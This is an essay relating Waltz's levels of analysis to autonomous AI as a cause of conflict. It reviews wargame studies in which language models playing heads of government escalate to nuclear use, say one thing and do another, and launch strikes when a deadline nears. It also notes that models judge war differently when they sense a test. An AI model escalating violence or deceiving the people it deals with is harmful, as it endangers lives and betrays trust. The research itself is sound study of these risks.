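# Waltz's three levels of analysis and autonomous AI as a cause of conflict

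## Waltz's three explanations of war and the question AI raises

The best-known way of classifying explanations for why wars recur comes from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013). His *Man, the State, and War* (1959) groups them by where they place the main cause: in human beings, in the way particular states are organised, or in the absence of a government above states. Waltz called each group an "image". Students of international relations still learn the subject through his scheme, more often under the name "levels of analysis".

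Waltz wrote about people and states, and it isn't obvious where an autonomous AI, which is neither, belongs in his scheme. Such a system chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal without human approval of each step. It might resemble a rash general, a small state or firm, or a technology like the railway or the nuclear missile that changes what everybody else has reason to fear. The choice matters because each explanation of war implies its own remedy, and a remedy aimed at the wrong cause will probably do little good.

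Researchers who count wars usually define war narrowly. Lopez and Johnson (2017), in *The Determinants of War in International Relations*, give a common definition of war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that kills at least 1,000 people in battle within twelve months. Wars between states are rare by that standard, at about one a year for every 14,000 pairs of states that might fight. No AI system acting on its own has come near that threshold, so the cases that bear on AI are mostly crises, attacks and exercises that fall short of war. Waltz's scheme still applies to them, because one can ask where the main cause of any conflict lies.

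### The three images and their remedies

The scheme began as an aid to exam revision. In the preface to the 2001 edition, Waltz recalls cramming the literature on power as a graduate student at Columbia and finding that authors who seemed to share a subject reached contradictory conclusions. He concluded that they had started from different pictures of the world. English liberals, for example, disagreed about the First World War in a way that more facts would not have settled. Most blamed the militarist and authoritarian character of the German state, but G. Lowes Dickinson blamed no single state, because he thought the lack of any proper international system had forced the leaders to act as they did.

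In Waltz's first image, the main causes of war lie in human nature and conduct, such as selfishness, misdirected aggression and stupidity. John Milton thought that people would keep making themselves miserable even if nothing outside could harm them. If he was right, the remedy is to change people, and Waltz collected proposals for doing so. The pacifist Beverly Nichols believed in the 1930s that war would vanish within a generation if the writer Norman Angell became educational dictator of the world. William James wanted to redirect young people's martial energy by drafting them to mine coal, build roads and wash dishes. Pessimists such as St Augustine and the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr agreed about the cause but had no hope of changing people. They settled for government at home, and Niebuhr also for a balance of power abroad.

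In Waltz's second image, the cause of war lies inside the state. Richard Cobden, the English free-trade politician, told an audience at Leeds in 1849 that the danger of war came from despotic Russia and Austria, and that a self-governing people would check any government that wanted to fight. The remedy is to turn bad states into good ones. Woodrow Wilson thought nations had a duty to help others reform, while Cobden thought such help unjustifiable. But within a few years of Cobden's speech, England went to war with Russia without having been attacked, and he lost his seat in 1857 for opposing the war.

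Waltz remained skeptical of this image. In 2000, Waltz noted that some American scholars had once admired imperial Germany as a model democracy, with a wide suffrage, honest elections and a free press. After August 1914, the French, British and Americans decided that it had been the wrong sort of democracy. If observers decide which states are peaceful only after a war has begun, the theory can predict little. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) argued that Marxists and liberals alike infer outcomes from the most striking attributes of the actors. It is just as easy to do this with AI, by examining what a system is like inside and inferring from that what will happen when it interacts with others.

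The third image locates the cause of war in the system of states. Waltz treats Jean-Jacques Rousseau as its chief thinker. Rousseau held that a person cannot begin to behave decently without some assurance that others will not be able to ruin him, and he applied the point to states. A peaceful state may have to consider attacking while it has the advantage, because its neighbour may attack once the advantage shifts. In this literature, anarchy means the absence of any authority above the states that can enforce agreements between them, not disorder. Those who accept this explanation disagree about the remedy. World federalists want to end anarchy through a world government, while hard-headed diplomats want to manage it by balancing power against power.

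Waltz insisted that a prescription has to address the cause identified in the analysis. Taking out a patient's appendix does nothing for infected tonsils. If human wickedness causes war, reforming constitutions will achieve little, and improving individuals will achieve little if the cause is anarchy. He added that a patient may have an infected appendix and infected tonsils at once, in which case one can't judge the likely effect of treating either without knowing how they interact.

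### Why a fixed human nature cannot explain war

Waltz argues against the first image, which attributes war to human nature, by pointing out that Europe was at peace in 1910 and at war in 1914. Many things changed in those four years, but human nature did not. If it caused the war, it also caused the peace, so it can't explain why one happened and not the other. Waltz compares this explanation to a runner saying he lost a race because he ran too slowly. That is true, but the runner would learn more by asking about his training, shoes and sleep.

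The argument is also practical. Augustine and Niebuhr saw human nature as the deepest cause of war and one that nobody can alter, so dwelling on it draws attention away from causes that people can do something about. Niebuhr partly conceded this. He drew little from human nature beyond the advice not to expect too much, and he based his politics on what he called secondary causes, such as how a society organises and checks power.

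Waltz's argument rules out only those individual-level explanations that rest on a constant factor, such as human nature. A particular leader's temper and misreading of the enemy could still have caused a particular war, because leaders differ and are replaced. The argument also applies poorly to AI. Two models from the same developer can behave very differently under pressure, and a developer can retrain or withdraw a model. So neither of Waltz's objections to human nature as an explanation, that it doesn't vary and that people can't change it, applies to an AI's dispositions. His argument gives no reason to dismiss a first-image explanation of something an AI did.

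The third image may also fail the test that the first one fails, since anarchy was as complete in 1910 as in 1914. Rolf (2025), in *What's wrong with these pictures?*, calls a version of this problem a fatal contradiction. In 1959 Waltz argued that agency cannot explain why war comes and goes because agency is constant, and twenty years later he argued that it cannot explain why war is always with us because it varies. These claims are easier to reconcile than Rolf allows if the first is about a human nature that everybody shares and the second is about the many kinds of state and leader that have all gone to war. But Rolf is right that Waltz changed what he wanted to explain. A constant, whether anarchy or human nature, can help explain why war recurs over the centuries but not why a particular war began when it did.

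### The stag hunt and the two kinds of cause

Waltz borrowed a story from Rousseau to show how anarchy could matter. Five hungry men, who have only just learned to talk to one another, happen to meet. A fifth of a stag would satisfy each of them, so they agree to trap one together. A hare would also satisfy any one of them, and when a hare comes within reach during the hunt, one man leaves his post to grab it. He eats, but the stag escapes through the gap and the others go hungry.

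Waltz traces the man's choice to his inability to count on the other hunters, rather than to greed or short-sightedness. Even a hunter who thinks ahead, and sees that he would do better over time if the group learned to hunt together, also sees that if he lets the hare go, the man beside him may chase it and leave him with nothing. Reason alone doesn't give him enough grounds to stay, because no one on the scene can make the others keep their word.

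A slight loss of trust can be enough to break up the hunt. Suppose the hunter thinks each of the other four will stay at his post with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. The chance that all four stay is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 0.66, so he should stay only if his share of the stag is worth at least one and a half hares to him. If he puts the probability at 0.8, the chance falls to about 0.41 and the share must be worth nearly two and a half hares. His character and appetite are the same in both cases, and only his estimate of the others differs.

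The same reasoning explains why Waltz had little faith in making states good one at a time. Under anarchy, one state whose intentions are in doubt is enough to make the others arm. Waltz later wrote that states under anarchy could be securely at peace only if every one of them were perfect and stayed that way.

How much anarchy explains here is open to dispute. Clarkson (2025), in *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism*, defends Waltz's reading of Rousseau but argues that anarchy alone isn't sufficient for rivalry. The parties must also be aware of themselves as lasting through time, or they would have no reason to worry about what others may do later. Clarkson lists four conditions that theorists generally require for a security dilemma, the situation in which what one state does to protect itself makes another less secure. The parties must live under anarchy, be able to attack, want to survive,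 and be uncertain of one another's intentions. When one party is an AI, the others can easily be uncertain of its intentions, but one would have to establish whether that particular system wants to survive in any sense that shapes its conduct.

Waltz keeps all three images in his conclusion but gives them different roles. An immediate cause brings about a particular war, such as one state's desire for territory that another holds or a frightened government's decision to strike first. A permissive cause is a condition that lets wars happen because nothing prevents them. Lopez and Johnson call these "efficient" and "permissive" causes. Waltz places the immediate causes in the first two images, because it is people and governments that form aims and make decisions, and the permissive cause in the third. He needs the first two images to identify the forces that drive policy, and the third to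 judge how much those forces matter and what results they produce.

Waltz's still-quoted thesis is that wars occur because "there is nothing to prevent them". An essay on the website E-International Relations asks whether this makes anarchy a cause of war or only a condition that makes war much easier without creating the will to fight. The second description, of a permissive cause, seems fairer on Waltz's own terms. It is still a substantial claim, because it implies that removing one aggressor will not end the danger when nothing would prevent the next one. In *Understanding Man, the State, and War* (2009), Suganami finds conceptual and logical errors in the steps by which Waltz reaches the third image. He attributes them partly to the fact that the book never quite worked out how the three images fit together.

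### The parts of structure

In 1959 Waltz wrote loosely of "the state system". Twenty years later, in *Theory of International Politics*, he replaced the phrase with a definition of structure, the arrangement in which units act. The units in his theory are states. A unit is an actor that a theory of the system treats as a single decision-maker with its own interests and resources.

Structure has three parts. The ordering principle is how authority is arranged among the units. In a hierarchy, some units are entitled to command and others must obey, while in anarchy none is entitled to command. The differentiation of functions is how much the units' jobs differ, as those of a legislature and a court do within one country. The distribution of capabilities is how power is spread among the units, for instance whether two states or five are far more powerful than the rest.

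Under anarchy, states are not differentiated by function, because they all have to do the same basic job. According to Lopez and Johnson, each must provide for its own survival and cannot rely on its neighbours' goodwill. The structure can therefore change in only two ways. Either someone sets up an authority over the states, or the distribution of capabilities shifts.

Waltz took the form of this theory from economics. A market pushes firms with different owners towards similar conduct because those that ignore prices fail, and anarchy similarly pushes states to behave alike. But anarchy mostly encourages caution. The prominent realist John Mearsheimer notes in *Reckless States and Realism* that Waltz's states try to be somewhat more powerful than their likely rivals, and that Waltz nowhere recommends war as a clever way to become so. So even within the theory, structure alone won't produce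 a war. Someone still has to blunder or want something badly enough to fight for it, and explaining that requires the first two images.

The political scientist J. David Singer had seen a related gap when he reviewed *Man, the State, and War* in 1960. He praised the book and defended its three levels. He thought pressure groups, classes and parties didn't need their own levels because they affect world politics mainly through the state. But he doubted that the international system was the most important cause of war. He suggested that the key variable might be "the way in which that system is perceived, evaluated, and responded to" by each state's decision-makers. Individuals have to work out what the system gives them reason to do, and they can also change the system.

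If Singer was right, anything that shapes how leaders see the world deserves attention, even if the distribution of power does not change. A machine that summarises intelligence, estimates the enemy's intentions and ranks the options would be a good example. Waltz's theory has no obvious place for such a machine, because he thought structural incentives affect any state that wants to survive, regardless of who interprets them.

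### Where a cause lies and what kind of thing an AI is

An image identifies where the cause of a conflict lies, whereas "individual", "unit" and "feature of structure" describe what kind of thing the AI is. People easily confuse these two questions, usually through two invalid inferences: that an AI agent must be something like a person because it acts, and that a conflict it starts must therefore have a first-image cause.

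Waltz replaced the word "level" with "image" at his wife's suggestion. He worried that people who think in levels tend to assume they can simply pick whichever one suits the subject, whereas an image is a claim about the world that can be wrong.

The human case shows why the questions are separate. A general is always an individual, but the cause of his attack can lie at any of Waltz's three levels. If he attacks because he is reckless, a first-image explanation is enough. If he attacks because his government promotes only officers who favour attack, the cause lies in the state. If he attacks because any general in his position would expect to lose everything by waiting, the cause lies in the international system.

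An AI adviser in the general's place might recommend a strike. Its training may have made it too ready to read threats as bluffs. The ministry that uses it may have dropped the rule that a second official must check its advice. The rival government may have bought a similar system and cut its own decision time to minutes, making it dangerous to wait. All three can be true of one system in one crisis, so a single AI can figure in causes at several levels. The question of which level AI belongs to is therefore unclear until someone specifies which AI, in which role, and which outcome they want to explain.

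### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Writers on AI policy have their own terms for causes, some of which come from the same tradition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, noted that most discussion divided the dangers into accident risk and misuse risk. Accident risk is the risk of harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands the road. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They added a structural perspective, which looks at how technology shapes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions, and how those incentives in turn shape the technology.

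Their historical example is the European railways before 1914, which nobody misused and which worked as designed. On one prominent and still contested account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis of mostly defensive decisions into a general war.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate the misuse, accident and structural perspectives by asking whether a risk would remain if one agent behaved differently. For misuse, one imagines that a malicious person had lost the motive or the access, and for accident, that an engineer had been more careful or more competent. If the change would greatly reduce the chance of harm, that agent is the right place to start. Structural risk is the risk that would remain. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow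 moving.

Their own second example shows that the test needs care. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that a jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. If one engineer had insisted on leaving the brake on, the pedestrian might have lived, so by this test the crash counts as an accident. But the pressure would have remained, and with it the risk of another crash after another shortcut. The answer therefore depends on whether one asks about a single event or about how often such events will happen, which is Waltz's distinction between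 immediate and permissive causes.

The same case can therefore fall under more than one of the three labels. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, argues that structure is a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the total danger is structural. One can ask instead how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular danger. The labels also don't correspond to Waltz's images. Misuse might be the work of one criminal or a government ministry, and an accident might begin in a model's training or in an army's procurement rules.

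The labels also imply judgments about blame, which the counterfactual does not. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that "accident" suggests something nobody could have foreseen, whereas a developer who knows of a danger and carries on has not had an accident. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the words suggest the opposite to him. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no one in particular did wrong. Both describe fairly what the words suggest to them, which is a good reason to treat who is responsible separately from what would have happened otherwise.

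The counterfactual is harder to apply to autonomous AI than to the human examples. In the 2019 article, one varies the behaviour of people, and the AI is equipment. If the AI chooses the steps itself, one can vary its behaviour too, but it is unclear what counts as one agent. A developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and replacing one copy with a better-behaved one might not change the outcome even if retraining the model would. In that case the test would give opposite answers about the same event, depending on whether the agent is the copy or the model.

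### Three candidate places for an autonomous AI

The AI can first be treated as an individual decision-maker, in the role that a leader or general has in a first-image explanation. The relevant facts are then its dispositions, including how readily it escalates, how it interprets threats, and whether it stops when told to. If this view is right, two different models in the same role should behave differently, and the natural remedies are to test models and retrain or remove any that behave badly.

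The AI might instead be a unit, as a state is in Waltz's theory or a firm is in a market. This is a much more demanding condition, because a unit has interests and resources of its own, and others have to bargain with it, deter it or fight it. A unit can be a group agent, an organised collection of members that forms judgements and acts on them as one. Firms and states are group agents, and a large number of AI agents working together could in principle be one too. A system that runs on a company's servers, and that the company can switch off, is not obviously a unit. A system that held money and computing power outside anyone else's control would more plausibly be one. Nobody would then be in a position to retrain it, and the remedies would resemble those that states use on each other.

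In the remaining place, the AI is part of the situation that the parties face, as the timetables were in 1914, rather than a party to the conflict. It can raise the danger while doing what its owners want. But "structure" has two meanings here, and an AI can be structural in one sense but not the other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the word for incentives and surroundings in general, which includes almost any technology that changes what people have reason to do. Waltz's structure has only its three parts, and under anarchy a new technology can change it only by shifting the distribution of capabilities. That restriction caused him difficulty with nuclear weapons, and it may be one reason why the war theorist Christopher Coker has proposed a fourth image. An AI that halved every government's decision time but left their relative power unchanged would be structural for Zwetsloot and Dafoe but not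 for Waltz.

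## Language models as national leaders in simulated nuclear crises

If an autonomous AI is like the individual leader in a first-image explanation, putting a different AI in the same post should change what happens. Researchers can test this on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They write a crisis scenario, ask one model to act as head of government, and then run the same scenario with another model. Historians can't do this with human leaders, because nobody can replay July 1914 with a different Kaiser.

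In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of military and foreign policy for invented nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated to a statistically significant degree, although peaceful actions were more common and nuclear strikes were rare. Xu and colleagues (2025) got similar results from twelve later models, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), the policy brief on Rivera's experiment, cites an earlier study, from 2021, in which wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

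Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 107 national-security experts and to language models simulating teams of such experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the scenario.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, simulated crises in which the two sides reacted to each other over many turns. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models also wrote about 780,000 words explaining their choices.

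The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and more nuclear warheads, while State Beta had a much larger army. Payne made Alpha's president cautious and worried about looking weak, and Beta's premier unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures.

Each turn, each model first assessed the crisis, its opponent's credibility and its own skill at forecasting. It then predicted the opponent's next move and stated how confident it was. Finally, it chose a signal (its declared intention) and an action, which could be quite different. Neither model saw the other's signal or action until both had chosen.

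The program then revealed both actions and shifted territory towards the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. Fighting wore down the forces on both sides. An action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that pushed it one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. A side won outright if its territorial lead reached five points. Otherwise play continued to the scenario's deadline, or to turn 40 if there was no deadline.

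The available actions formed a ladder of 30 rungs, adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The rungs ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne described the rungs to the models only in words, but assigned each one a number for his own analysis. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration counted as 125, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target as 450, a threat to destroy major cities as 850, and strategic nuclear war as 1,000.

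### Threats and use

At least one side made nuclear signals in all 21 games, and both sides did in 95%. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of strategic attack in 76%. The repeated 95% figure makes threats and use easy to confuse. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95% for threats in its opening line and later quotes Payne giving the same figure for use. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports tactical use in about 75% of games and strategic threats in about half, but neither figure matches the paper.

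Even the paper's figure for use may be too high. Payne counts every action at 450 or above as tactical use, but the rungs at 850 and 950 are threats, not detonations. He mentions three strategic threats that the rules discounted, and the rules discounted such threats only when neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. So a game could in principle count towards the 95% without a detonation. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* converted the percentage into 20 of 21 matches with at least one tactical weapon used, which is more definite than Payne's counting method allows.

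Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule raised its choices from 950 and 725. The jump from 725 was the largest the rule allowed. The online post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions how Payne designed and interpreted this rule. The criticism is fair because a reader who hears of three strategic strikes will probably assume that a model chose each one.

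Nuclear escalation seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions of all kinds, including mere signals. After actions at 450 or above, the figure was 18% in the main text and 14% in an appendix. In *Shall we play a game?*, a short account for the university's website, Payne (2026) instead gave 25% as the rate after tactical nuclear use, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* repeated this. No model chose any of the eight rungs that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took, in about 7% of choices, was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions.

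### Different models in the same position

The three models played very differently. The table excludes each model's game against itself from the wins but includes it in the other rows.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Average action without a deadline | 187 | 78 | 183 |
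| Average action with a deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or above | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or above | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it reached 1,000 | none | 14%, by accident | 7%, by choice |

Claude escalated steadily with or without a deadline, and usually stopped at threatening to destroy cities. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust, but at middle levels it went further than announced in 70% of cases. GPT-5.2 mostly did what it announced, but without a deadline it mostly announced restraint, so its opponents learned that they could pressure it. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. It chose strategic nuclear war on turn 4 of a scenario in which intelligence reports warned that the enemy was about to strike.

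The clearest comparison comes from a scenario in which three allies watch to see whether their protector backs down. The crisis between Claude and Gemini reached 850 and ended in 16 turns, while the one between Claude and GPT-5.2 peaked at 575 and lasted 19 turns. When GPT-5.2 faced itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. The outcomes differed even though the countries, forces and stakes were the same and only the models in charge changed, as a first-image explanation predicts.

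### The same model in a different situation

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It reached 450 in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one, and its median peak rose from 175 to 900. In a contest over mineral deposits that would go to whoever held more territory after turn 15, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. Claude's and Gemini's average actions differed little between the two kinds of game, but Claude lost all three of its deadline games against GPT-5.2. In one of them, it led by almost four of the five points it needed with one turn left. It had taken GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve.

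Payne attributes the change to the deadline, but the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too. In one, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that their government faced destruction and that they must consider all options. The open-ended scenarios, which concerned alliances and rising powers, included nothing comparable. Payne concedes in a footnote that he can't fully separate the two influences, but he thinks the deadline is the more likely explanation because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. He also mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. That would be the right comparison, but his list of open-ended games includes no first-strike game.

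Whichever part of the scenario mattered, the change in GPT-5.2's behavior came from outside the model, so a test of its character alone would have missed it. Someone who had watched GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have called it safe. Gemini made a similar mistake just before the strike, when it predicted that GPT-5.2 was bluffing.

Payne presents both findings as a challenge to structural realism, the school of thought traced to Waltz that explains world politics by how power is spread among states. The challenge seems weaker than he suggests. Waltz used the first two images to explain the decision to fight a particular war, so he could accept that two leaders with the same forces might act differently. Structure in Waltz's sense also stayed constant, since every game had two nuclear powers with no authority over them and Payne did not vary their capabilities. GPT-5.2's behaviour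 changed because of a deadline, which is part of the surroundings in which a leader decides and so fits the broader structural perspective of Zwetsloot and Dafoe better than the third image.

A simpler experiment separates the effect of the model from that of the situation more cleanly. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, wrote the first nine rounds of a game in advance and asked nine models to choose only the tenth and last move. The model's side had nuclear weapons and the opponent had none, so a launch guaranteed victory. When the model's side was about to win anyway, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in none of 30 runs and GPT-5.2 launched in all 30. When the model's side would lose unless it launched, Opus launched in 90% of runs. The launch rate therefore depended heavily on both the model and the situation.

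### Objections to the simulations

Payne accepts that 21 games are enough to pick out major patterns but not to give robust statistical confidence. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, repeated every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% it chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others, so a single run can be misleading. Even so, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly in how they handled escalation. The first-image finding therefore doesn't depend on Payne's small sample, although some of his descriptions of individual models might.

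A more serious objection is that the rules rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and territory decided the winner. Threats to destroy cities also counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. A nuclear exchange cost a player some of its forces, but deaths did not affect the score. *Trigger-Happy AI?*, a blog post, attributes the escalation to the rules of a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. The rules can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns under them without a nuclear strike, but they may well explain why no model ever made a concession.

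Some experimental evidence supports this objection. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe games they ran at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words, and they found ways out of the crisis. They still avoided war when League and Dawson gave Red more tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when Red was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms. The extra weapons changed the distribution of capabilities, which Waltz counts as part of structure, but they had less effect than one sentence about Red's goal. However, each version had only a few runs, and League and Dawson present their explanation only as a rival hypothesis. They propose a few hundred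 runs with a single model and a single scenario, varying the goals and the menu of moves separately, which would do more to settle the question than another tournament.

Jensen and colleagues also found restraint. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. GPT-5.2 was one of these models, and its results have varied widely across three tests. It almost never chose nuclear use in the questionnaire, reached at least 450 in all of Payne's deadline games, and launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's test. The questionnaire had no opponent and no score. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike increased GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use by only about four percentage points. It is hard to tell which test is closest to a real crisis, where leaders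 have goals but could lose a great deal even if they achieve them.

Critics can also object that the models were playing a part. Beta's profile described a leader whose style was "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini described itself in almost the same words. Payne replies that every model played both countries and kept its own style in each. He adds that if Cold War history had been steering the models, they should all have behaved like cautious Cold War leaders. This is a good answer to the charge that the briefing created the differences between models, but it doesn't show that a model would do the same outside a game. Touchent presented the launch decision as a board game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly, and *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests that the appearance of a test also matters. Models may also repeat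 history instead of reasoning about the current case. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened.

Finally, the models in the tournament are no longer the newest. Claude Sonnet 4 was already a generation behind its two rivals, which *Trigger-Happy AI?* notes came out months after Claude Sonnet 4.5. Payne expected his models to be superseded soon and called for tests of whether later models show the same patterns. The later studies changed both the game and the models, so they can't show whether newer models would be calmer in Payne's game. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to each other's moves and found that even models aware of the danger could be drawn into a spiral of move and countermove. He calls this evidence anecdotal.

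Payne's broader defence is that he never meant the games as forecasts. The states and victory conditions are deliberately artificial, and he told Axios that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He studies the models because governments already use them to advise human strategists. Those strategists benefit from knowing that a model can lose its caution when the framing changes, even if nobody knows how often this would happen in a real crisis.

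### Why dispositions matter more for AI

Waltz objected to explaining war by human nature because human nature is constant and nobody can change it. Neither objection applies to these models. Their dispositions differ enough to help explain why one crisis escalated and another didn't, and a ministry that finds its model too ready to recommend a strike can replace it or have it retrained.

Payne suspects that training produced GPT-5.2's restraint. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the highly rated ones. Raters tend to dislike aggressive answers, so a model might learn to avoid escalation even in a game where escalation wins. Payne can't prove this from outside OpenAI, and he acknowledges that other differences between the models could explain the pattern. If he is right, the training made GPT-5.2 slower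 to escalate but didn't prevent it from escalating. Even under a deadline, GPT-5.2 never chose the top rung, and it described its strikes as limited to military targets.

Dispositions that are easy to change can also change by accident. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a prompt in English with no instruction about which language to reason in, it launched in 40% of runs. With an added instruction to do all its reasoning in Japanese, it launched in 37%, but when the instruction specified English, it launched in 93%. An official who added the English instruction to a prompt would have no reason to think that it affected the advice on nuclear weapons.

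So the first-image remedy is more promising for AI than it was for people, but it needs a lot of testing. Testers would have to repeat each crisis many times, vary the deadline, goal and language, and start again after each retraining, because results for one version may not hold for the next.

### Copies of one model

A model can run in many copies at once, and several governments could take advice from the same one, whereas replacing a reckless general affects only one army. League and Dawson point out that every instance of a model has the same biases, so running it a thousand times measures its behaviour precisely without revealing those biases. Testers can find them only by comparing the model with something else.

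Rival governments are more likely to misread a crisis at the same time if they use copies of the same model. Suppose a model would mistake a certain kind of radar fault for an attack in one crisis out of 20. Two governments using different models with that error rate would both make the mistake in one crisis out of 400 if the errors were independent, compared with one out of 20 if they used copies that always erred together. Answers collected by Jensen and colleagues suggest that real copies would fall between these extremes, because a model's answers are often inconsistent. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, both governments would be wrong in about one crisis out of 38, more than ten times as often as with independent errors.

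A crisis does not necessarily get worse when both sides use the same model. When Payne's models played against themselves, the two copies of Claude reached the nuclear rungs of the escalation ladder on turn 4 and finished on turn 7, while the two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without a strike. These were single games in different scenarios, so they are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that two copies of a cautious model may reassure each other. The danger is greatest when the models share a blind spot. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although each was prompted to consider doing so. The models also tended to treat their opponents' accidents as deliberate. Buying models from different developers would not have avoided this problem, because all three models had the same fault.

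## Governments that use AI in deciding whether to fight

In Payne's tournament, a language model played the head of government. Real governments are more likely to use a model for a smaller job, such as summarising intelligence or predicting a rival's next move, and leave the decision to a president or cabinet. This use of AI falls under Waltz's second image because the state is still the actor that goes to war, and AI changes how its officials reach that decision.

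Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Steven Miller of Harvard edited a special issue of *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance* on the subject. In their introduction, *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) point out that most work on military AI deals with weapons and targeting once a war has begun. They focus on the decision to start a war, and on AI systems that already exist rather than a future superintelligence.

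### Two ways into the decision

According to Erskine and Miller, governments can use AI in two ways when deciding whether to fight. One is automated self-defence, in which a government lets a system respond to certain threats by itself, and the response may amount to starting a war. For example, a system might answer a cyberattack, or two unmanned submarines might escalate an encounter that neither government intended. The other is decision support, in which a system supplies predictions or recommendations and people make the final decision.

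Decision support is closer to everyday use. American special forces, working with Silicon Valley contractors, have reportedly tested a tool for predicting Taliban attacks, and intelligence agencies already use AI to collect and analyse information. Erskine and Miller call a more direct role in decisions on war "imminent and inevitable", though they concede their proposal is still speculative.

In her work on automated self-defence, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks constructs three scenarios in which a state's autonomous system starts a war by mistake, and asks how careful the state must have been to escape responsibility under international law. In one, an underwater vehicle can't tell that a shot is meant as a warning, and this helps turn an encounter into a war. A human captain would probably have understood the shot. But a government sent the vehicle out with permission to respond, so Deeks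 looks for fault in the state's precautions.

In another article that Erskine and Miller summarise, Erskine and Jenny Davis consider how decision-support systems affect the state as an organisation. They argue that as these systems spread through ministries, a state will become less able to learn from its own conduct, and so less responsive when other states condemn it. Britain's Chilcot inquiry, which reported in 2016, could reconstruct how ministers came to invade Iraq in 2003 because officials had kept minutes and memos. If an opaque system had supplied the decisive assessment, a later inquiry might find out what it recommended but not why. Erskine and Davis seem right that the reasons would be lost, but too pessimistic about records, since software can log every question and answer, while ministers' private conversations are not recorded so fully.

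### Deference to machine advice

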